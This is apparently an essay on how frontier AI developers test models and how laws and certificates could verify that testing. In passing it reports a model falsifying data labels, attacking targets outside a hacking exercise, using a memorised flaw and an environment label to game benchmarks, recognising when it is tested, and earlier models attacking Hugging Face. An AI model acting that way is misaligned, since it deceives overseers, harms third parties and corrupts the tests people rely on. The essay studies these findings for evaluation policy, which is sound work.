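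Extra computing power can't always make up for having less time to test. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and break in without human help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. A tester who stopped the run after a day would have recorded a failure. Because the full attempt took 41 hours, even three days would have been too short to finish it, study the result and run a second attempt of the same length. More machines would have allowed several attempts at once, but the tester couldn't have used the results of one to plan the others.

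### Does competition shorten testing?

In the earlier example, two developers racing to release first each ran half as many tests as they would have run alone. Real developers may plausibly behave this way too, but that is hard to show.

A developer might give outsiders little time to test a model because competitors are pushing it to release quickly, but also because it finishes its models late, relies mainly on its own staff, or has automated tests that now run faster. According to miclchen, Anthropic described its arrangements for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". This confirms that the testers had to hurry, but doesn't explain why.

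If competition were the main cause, testing periods should shrink when a rival is about to release a similar model and lengthen when a developer is well ahead. Checking this would require knowing when testers got access and when rivals launched for many models, including those whose developers published nothing. The table's largest set of comparable figures, from METR's work with OpenAI, has five entries. The testing periods rise from six days to three weeks and then fall to two weeks, while the models became more capable and so needed longer tests. Five entries are too few to separate the effect of rivals from the effect of the models' growing capability.

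Outside access is also only one part of testing. A developer could shorten that access while expanding its own tests, and outsiders couldn't tell without knowing the total testing effort.

Developers can cut back on testing if they want to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing severe risks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary. Competition could therefore reduce testing, but this doesn't show that it has.

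There is better evidence that developers act on their test results. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

In a more recent case, OpenAI determined before releasing Astra that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after earlier models attacked the company Hugging Face while attempting hacking exercises. It now added encryption, continuous monitoring and tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

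The Next Web (2026) reports that the Critical level led OpenAI to slow the release. The released version refuses to write demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw, and business customers don't get access until an administrator switches it on. OpenAI plans to give vetted security teams a different kind of access. In the theory's terms, OpenAI reduced x, the extent of its release, after a bad signal.

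These cases are better evidence of how responsive developers are than of how much they test. OpenAI also had its own reasons to be careful after the attack on Hugging Face, including its reputation and the security of its systems. It might not have slowed the release as much if the danger had been only to others.

### What more runs can and cannot find

Apollo's test of Astra shows how a large number of runs can reveal rare misbehavior. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

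In 20,000 further runs, the instructions explained the harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three for tests with no failures, this supports a falsification rate below 0.015%, but only for this task with these instructions. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence of how the model behaves in general, partly because it had so little time and partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, a problem that more runs can't correct.

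The choice of instructions to test can matter more than the number of runs. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who used only the more explicit instructions could have done 50,000 runs and estimated the rate precisely, at about 0.4%, without learning that it rose to 12% when the instructions didn't mention the internet.

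For the hardest abilities, testers run out of tasks before they run out of computing power. Irregular's set of 226 challenges includes seven that it classes as Elite, and Astra solved none of them. If these seven are a random sample of equally hard challenges, a model that can solve about a third of such challenges could still plausibly get this result. Astra scored 78% on OpenAI's 41 research bugs, but with so few bugs, its success rate on bugs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 88%. Testing it again on the same 41 bugs would show how consistent it is, but wouldn't narrow that range much.

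### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can also be large, difficult and faulty. OpenAI reports several such problems in the Astra card.

Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Google's V8 software into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another it had learned in training. OpenAI therefore thinks the score may be inflated. It also built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

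In a biology test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model used a label containing "single_true" in the computer environment to determine that only one would. OpenAI has retired the test. In another benchmark, the public grading program couldn't reliably determine which software flaw an attack had used, so OpenAI added a second grader.

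How testers count refusals can determine whether a model reaches a warning level. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the experts' level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. But the model had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knew, the score rose to 90%.

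Developers also make ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its results on a set of medical tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists changes made in the first two weeks after publication, including a benchmark score that fell from 70.7% to 70.6%. Published corrections are a good sign, but a certificate would have to specify which version of the results it covered.

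### Doubling the runs when errors are shared

The largest test in the Astra card simulated 54,218 coding tasks. OpenAI took tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra redo that step. Another language model imitated the computer system's responses. A monitoring program then graded any misbehaviour in Astra's actions. It flagged 34 actions as serious, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

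With 34 flags, chance alone gives the estimated rate a standard error of about 17%. But all the verdicts come from the same monitor. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, it will overlook it in every task. Suppose that this shared error has a standard deviation of 40% of the true rate, a figure chosen only for illustration. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total error is

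√(0.17² + 0.40²) ≈ 0.44.

If OpenAI doubled the number of tasks, the part due to chance would fall from 17% to 12%, but the shared part would stay at 40%, so the total would fall only to 42%. If OpenAI instead kept the original tasks and averaged the verdicts of two equally unreliable monitors with unrelated errors, the shared part would fall to 28% and the total to 33%.

| Tasks | Monitors | Error from chance | Shared error | Total |
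|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54,218 | 1 | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| 108,436 | 1 | 12% | 40% | 42% |
| 54,218 | 2 | 17% | 28% | 33% |

A second monitor from the same developer might well miss the same problems as the first, in which case it would help little. This is one reason to value outside testers even when they run far fewer tests than the developer does.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate by itself. If the monitor misses the same share of serious actions by both models, Astra still takes about half as many as the other model. The simulated computer system is another source of error shared by all the tasks. OpenAI checked the simulation by asking a language model to tell the simulated steps from the original ones. It mistook the simulated step for the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

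### What a certificate could record

Leister's certificates reveal e, the quality of a firm's signal. But an auditor can easily count only inputs to e, and a developer that wanted a good certificate at low cost could increase those inputs without learning much more.

| Entry | How an auditor could check it | How a developer could pad it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | Pick random entries from the log and inspect the full records | Repeat easy prompts or near-copies |
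| Length of runs | Compare the log with the machines' own records | Leave stalled runs going |
| Outside access | Ask the testers for their dates and conditions | Offer an unfinished version, or slow access |
| Computing power | Compare the figure with bills and machine records | Use wasteful attack programs |
| Staff | Interview the testers and check their time sheets | Count people who barely took part |
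| Methods | Plant faults and see whether the tests find them | Tune the tests to the faults that auditors usually plant |

Checking that test runs took place takes fairly little work. If a developer has invented 5% of the entries in a log, an auditor who inspects 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, however long the log is. But only an expert who understands what the tests are for can judge whether 10,000 genuine runs include more than 100 that are meaningfully different.

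Even a simple entry on a certificate, such as how long testers had access, needs a definition. According to OpenAI's card for o3, METR's work on the model "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it had three weeks. Both are right if OpenAI counted working days. The length of access is also hard to interpret without knowing the conditions. Apollo had three days with Astra, but had fast access to a version with visible written reasoning for only two of them. UK AISI, using the ordinary customer interface, sometimes received no summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of them were missing on long hacking tasks. A certificate could therefore record how many runs per day the testers could make, whether they saw the model's reasoning, and whether they had the version that customers would later use.

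The number of attack attempts can change how safe a model looks. With 15 attempts per scenario, Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. A developer that tested Sol with single attempts could publish the 2.1%, and Sol would look about four times as safe as Astra with its 15-attempt rate of 8.5%, even though Sol is easier to attack. The per-attempt figures are rough because real scenarios differ in difficulty.

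Computing power is perhaps the easiest measure of testing to track, but also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI says its newer attack programs test more effectively with the same amount of computing. A developer that improved its methods could therefore report fewer chip-hours even though its tests were more informative. A minimum number of chip-hours would not credit this improvement and might discourage it.

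### Certifying what the tests can detect

Planting faults comes closest to measuring signal quality directly. An auditor could prepare 20 versions of a model, train a dangerous habit into half of them and ask the developer to identify which ones have it. If the developer's tests classify 18 of the 20 correctly, their accuracy is 90%, which means an e of 0.8 in the simple good-or-bad version of the theory. With only 20 versions, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 70% and 97%, and e between about 0.4 and 0.94.

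OpenAI already does something similar with its monitor. No genuine case has ever triggered the monitor's category for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, so OpenAI uses artificial cases to check that the category works. The method's weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. If an auditor always planted the same kind of fault, the result would also reflect how well the developer had prepared for the audit.

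How much an outsider can verify depends on access. Someone who has only the system card can check little more than whether its figures are consistent. The published account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report, which contains details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers. An auditor bound to secrecy could compare that report with the published account. An auditor who also had the logs and the model could repeat some of the tests. OpenAI asks the firms that look for jailbreaks to submit records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them, and an auditor could also ask for records of failed attacks.

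None of this would reveal a test that the developer ran but left out of the log, the problem that trial registries address in medicine. OpenAI retired two biology tests with the Astra release and replaced them with three new ones. It published the old results one last time and said it had begun work on the replacements before it started testing Astra. A register with dated entries would let outsiders confirm the order of events, so they wouldn't have to wonder whether a developer had dropped a test because of the result.

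Registration makes one developer's record more trustworthy, but doesn't make it comparable with another's. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's, and would like the leading developers to cooperate so that each runs every test that any of them runs. A certificate that recorded 10,000 runs of a common test would then mean roughly the same for all of them. Sharing tests would also save each developer the work of inventing its own, although they might then all miss the same problems.

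Common tests become less informative as models learn the answers from their training data. Astra, for example, remembered a flaw on ExploitBench. An independent body could keep some of the common tests secret and replace them for every release. Each replacement would cost money and require experts who could write tasks hard enough for the newest models.

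## What do laws and codes require developers to do and reveal about testing?

A developer can voluntarily show its testing logs to an auditor. Laws in the European Union (EU) and three American states now require developers to reveal some of what those logs contain, or soon will. A rule can require a developer to test, to meet a minimum amount or quality of testing, to publish its testing effort, to publish its results, or to have an outsider check. In the table, "own plan" means that the developer has to do only the testing its own published safety plan calls for.

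| Rule | Requires testing | Sets a minimum effort | Makes effort public | Makes results public | Requires outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | "State of the art", no figures | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (optional) | Yes | Standards for methods, time and resources | No | Summaries, in some cases | Yes, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Own plan | No | Outsiders' involvement only | Summaries | No |
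| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Own plan | No | Outsiders' involvement only | Summaries | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Own plan | No | Outsiders' involvement only | Summaries | Yes, every year |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish how many tests it ran, how long they took, or how much staff time or computing power they used. The White House Accord of September 2026 and the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators are voluntary, and they mainly concern outside verification.

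### Telling a regulator or telling the market

Suppose a health inspector reads the baker's record of tastings but keeps it confidential. The record doesn't work as a certificate, because the café next door and the bakery across the street learn nothing about his testing, so he gains nothing by trying to impress them. But the inspector can order him to run more tastings if she thinks he has run too few.

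Enforcement can matter much more than certification. In the two-firm example, certification barely increased testing by the two partners, but an inspector could enforce their joint optimum of 7.5 tests each without disclosing any records.

Everyone can read a law, so a minimum that the inspector is known to enforce also gives the market some information. The café owner can assume that the baker has run at least 7.5 tastings, but she can't distinguish a baker who has just met the minimum from one who has run twenty, so the baker has no strategic reason to exceed it.

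The American and European rules send information to different readers.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| EU report on a model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office, before release |
| State-law summaries of risk assessments and results | Everyone, by the day of release |
| State-law summaries of risks from models used inside the company | A state office, normally every three months |
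| Illinois audit report, with redactions | Everyone, within 30 days after the developer receives it |
| Illinois audit report, without redactions | The auditor, the developer and possibly state officials |

Rivals and partners can respond only to what everyone receives, and only if it arrives before they have made their own decisions.

### Europe: reports to a regulator

The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced abilities and could affect the whole European market. The law (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*) requires these providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's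 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin to enforce them a year later by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them.

"State of the art" is a minimum standard that changes with developers' methods. If one developer invents a better test and the method spreads, its rivals may have to adopt it to stay within the law. But the standard stops rising if the leading developers all stop improving their methods.

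The Code of Practice gives more detail, though signing it is voluntary and providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, says that signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to find out what a model can do. These methods must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If a developer fears skilled hackers, typing a few questions into a chat window isn't enough. The developer may have to give the model tools, more computing time per answer or extra training before concluding that it can't break into a network.

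Signatories to the Code also promise outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

| What evaluators need | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Access | The model's internal calculations and written reasoning; the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | The model's specification, relevant training data, earlier test results |
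| Time | Enough for the evaluation |
| Other resources | Computing budget, staff, engineering support |

This is much more than UK AISI had when it tested Astra through the ordinary customer interface. Signatories also promise not to undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers. Without such a promise, a developer could learn the questions and prepare its next model for them.

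Most of these promises depend on what "adequate" means. The Code has a guideline for time, 20 business days, but no comparable figure for computing power or staff. A regulator could therefore more easily fault a developer that gave outsiders three days than one that gave them a month but too few machines.

A signatory can avoid outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first exception spares developers from repeating every test for a minor update, but it makes the judgement of similarity important, especially if the update has abilities that the old tests didn't cover. The second could matter in practice because experienced evaluators are scarce.

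The results go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories must give the Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report covers how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks. Under the Code, signatories need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

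A rival therefore learns little from the European rules about how much a particular developer has tested. In the theory's terms, the rules set a required minimum that a regulator can check, rather than providing a certificate of testing effort.

### California: a public summary of a private plan

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies much more on public disclosure than the EU's rules do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts the law's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators.

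California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident, such as one involving a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

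By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release, so outside testing can start before the developer publishes the summaries.

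The law makes only one part of testing effort public, which is the involvement of outsiders. A developer could report that a named organisation worked on the model for three weeks, or only that some outside experts took part. Either report might satisfy the law, but the first would give a business customer much more information.

For the rest, the law enforces whatever the developer has promised. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to run a test 10,000 times for every model, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both run it 5,000 times, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The law lets a developer make a costly commitment that partners can believe, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer may also change its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

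The duty to summarise results gives developers a second reason to keep their frameworks vague. A toymaker who had to disclose bad results gained less from testing. A developer that fears the result of a particular test can leave that test out of its framework and so avoid any specific duty to summarise the result. The law limits this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

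Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and rivals may not know that an internal model exists.

The final law does not require audits. Amendments in an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

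Two other Californian bills from 2025 dealt with who would do such checks. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. Both address a problem that SB 53 leaves open, which is that customers learn little from an audit if they can't judge the auditor.

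### New York: the records that developers no longer have to keep

The New York legislature's original RAISE Act had the most precise rule on testing of any of these laws. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act required large developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. They had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards.

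This rule would have given auditors much of the information they need. To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know the prompts, the settings, the model version and usually the number of runs. A record of all this would also make padding easier to spot.

But the law required developers to publish only the safety protocol, with redactions, so rivals and customers would not have seen these records. The records could have helped an investigator after an accident, and the prospect of an investigation might have made developers more careful.

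The original law also set a minimum safety standard for the product itself. It barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

Neither duty will take effect. When Hochul signed the law, she announced that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. She objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repeal the original article and replace it with one modelled on California's law. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*,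 checked on 24 October 2026, still has the amended wording, with no duty to record tests.

The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), requires the same kinds of public summary as California's but is slightly stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and must report on internal use at least every three months unless the state agrees to a longer interval. These reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must limit access to them but may share them with other parts of government.

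The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies that the main duties cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. If skipping a month of tests lets such a company release before a rival, a fine of that size may not deter it.

The new office may restore some of what the amendments removed. It can write rules to carry out the law and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. A rule that made developers publish the number of runs and the length of outside access would come close to certifying effort. Another bill, listed by the New York State Senate, would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. It was in committee in June 2026.

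### Illinois: an auditor for the plan

Illinois has added annual audits, a check that California dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house in May 2026. The governor signed the bill in July, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audits as the main difference from the laws in California and New York.

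The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer also chooses the auditor, so an auditor that expects to be hired again may have a reason to be lenient.

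The auditor may see all the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to run new tests on the model, so an audit could consist entirely of reading records and interviewing staff.

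The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and public reports. If the developer promised 10,000 runs in its framework, the auditor can look for them in the log, but there is much less to check if it promised only appropriate testing. In the audit report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. The auditor doesn't have to estimate how likely the tests were to find a dangerous ability, which is closer to what the theory means by signal quality.

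Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Illinois audit is the closest thing in these laws to a certificate, because an outsider vouches for the developer and rivals can read the result. How useful the result is to rivals depends on what the developer redacts. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a detailed account of the tests could fall under several of these headings. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed, as far as it can without revealing the information itself.

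Another weakness is that annual audits can come long after a model's release. Two models released as close together as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could both come out between audits, and customers might use them for a year before reading an auditor's verdict. Audits can still affect what a developer does before release if it expects an auditor to compare its system cards with its logs later. The Act also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, to make claims about models easier to verify.

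### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who reported only to the board would give directors better information about their own company, but rivals would not see the findings and so could not respond to them.

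Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Because embedded evaluators can follow testing as it happens, they could notice a test that was never logged. If they stayed, they could also provide the continuous monitoring that a company in a race needs to make its caution believable. But the pledges could work as certification only if the evaluators were free to publish what they saw.

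Government institutes test models by agreement too. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that by May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had begun making voluntary agreements with developers for unclassified tests of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also reports that the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some models could be released.

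A clearance system could enforce a minimum without publishing anything. A government institute can also inform the market by publishing its test results, as UK AISI did for Astra. The choice depends partly on security, because a full account of how testers got a model to attack a network could help others do the same.

### A federal law that could replace the states' rules

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national version of these rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Before a release, these developers would have to disclose which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did about it. The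 maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

The draft would halve Illinois's wait for an audit. It would also have the government license auditors, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient one. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system of independent verification organisations, and that Illinois had the only American AI law requiring outside audits at the time.

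The draft was later split into several bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information about those models and submit to review by independent verification organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

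The most disputed part is pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would still apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported the change ten days later, when the full text was still unpublished.

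The revision matters for certification because a federal law that replaced the state laws could remove Illinois' published audits and put confidential reviews in their place. That might enforce a minimum standard better while giving rivals and customers less information. If the federal law only set a floor, a state could still require developers to publish more. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by allowing developers to comply with its incident-reporting and audit rules through federal ones, but only if the federal rules include equivalent or stricter audits.

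As of 2 December 2026, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be a priority but think the states may move faster.

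### Size instead of position

In Leister's theory, the firms worth certifying are those in particular network positions, such as a mill with several partners, but none of the laws selects firms this way. The three states use the same thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

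Two developers that have equal revenue and train equally large models have the same duties, even if one sells access to hundreds of businesses that build on its model and the other uses its model only in its own chatbot and competes with everyone. Yet the first may test less than is best for its partners, and the second may test more than is best for the firms as a group. Identical duties are easier to defend for dangers to outsiders, because a model that can help someone attack a power station is dangerous whatever its maker's place in the market.

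Size does partly indicate a company's position in the supply chain, because the companies that train the largest models often supply others. The laws' duties therefore fall mostly on upstream companies, which avoids the weak, downstream-only minimum that backfired in Laufer and colleagues' model.

The repealed New York law also covered some models that a developer had trained on the output of a larger one (distillation), if the computing cost more than $5 million. But the developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company that copied a large model's abilities would still have been exempt. The FRONTIER Act would tie requirements more explicitly to a company's place in the supply chain, with the lightest requirements for companies that only use AI tools built by others.

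A travel agency that adds a little training to a provider's model has no testing duties under the three state laws. The EU Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), doesn't apply to the agency either, because it covers providers of models with systemic risk, not the systems that other companies build with them. Under the Code, the provider should still consider, as far as it can reasonably foresee, what other software its customers will connect to the model and how much computing power the model will have when they use it.
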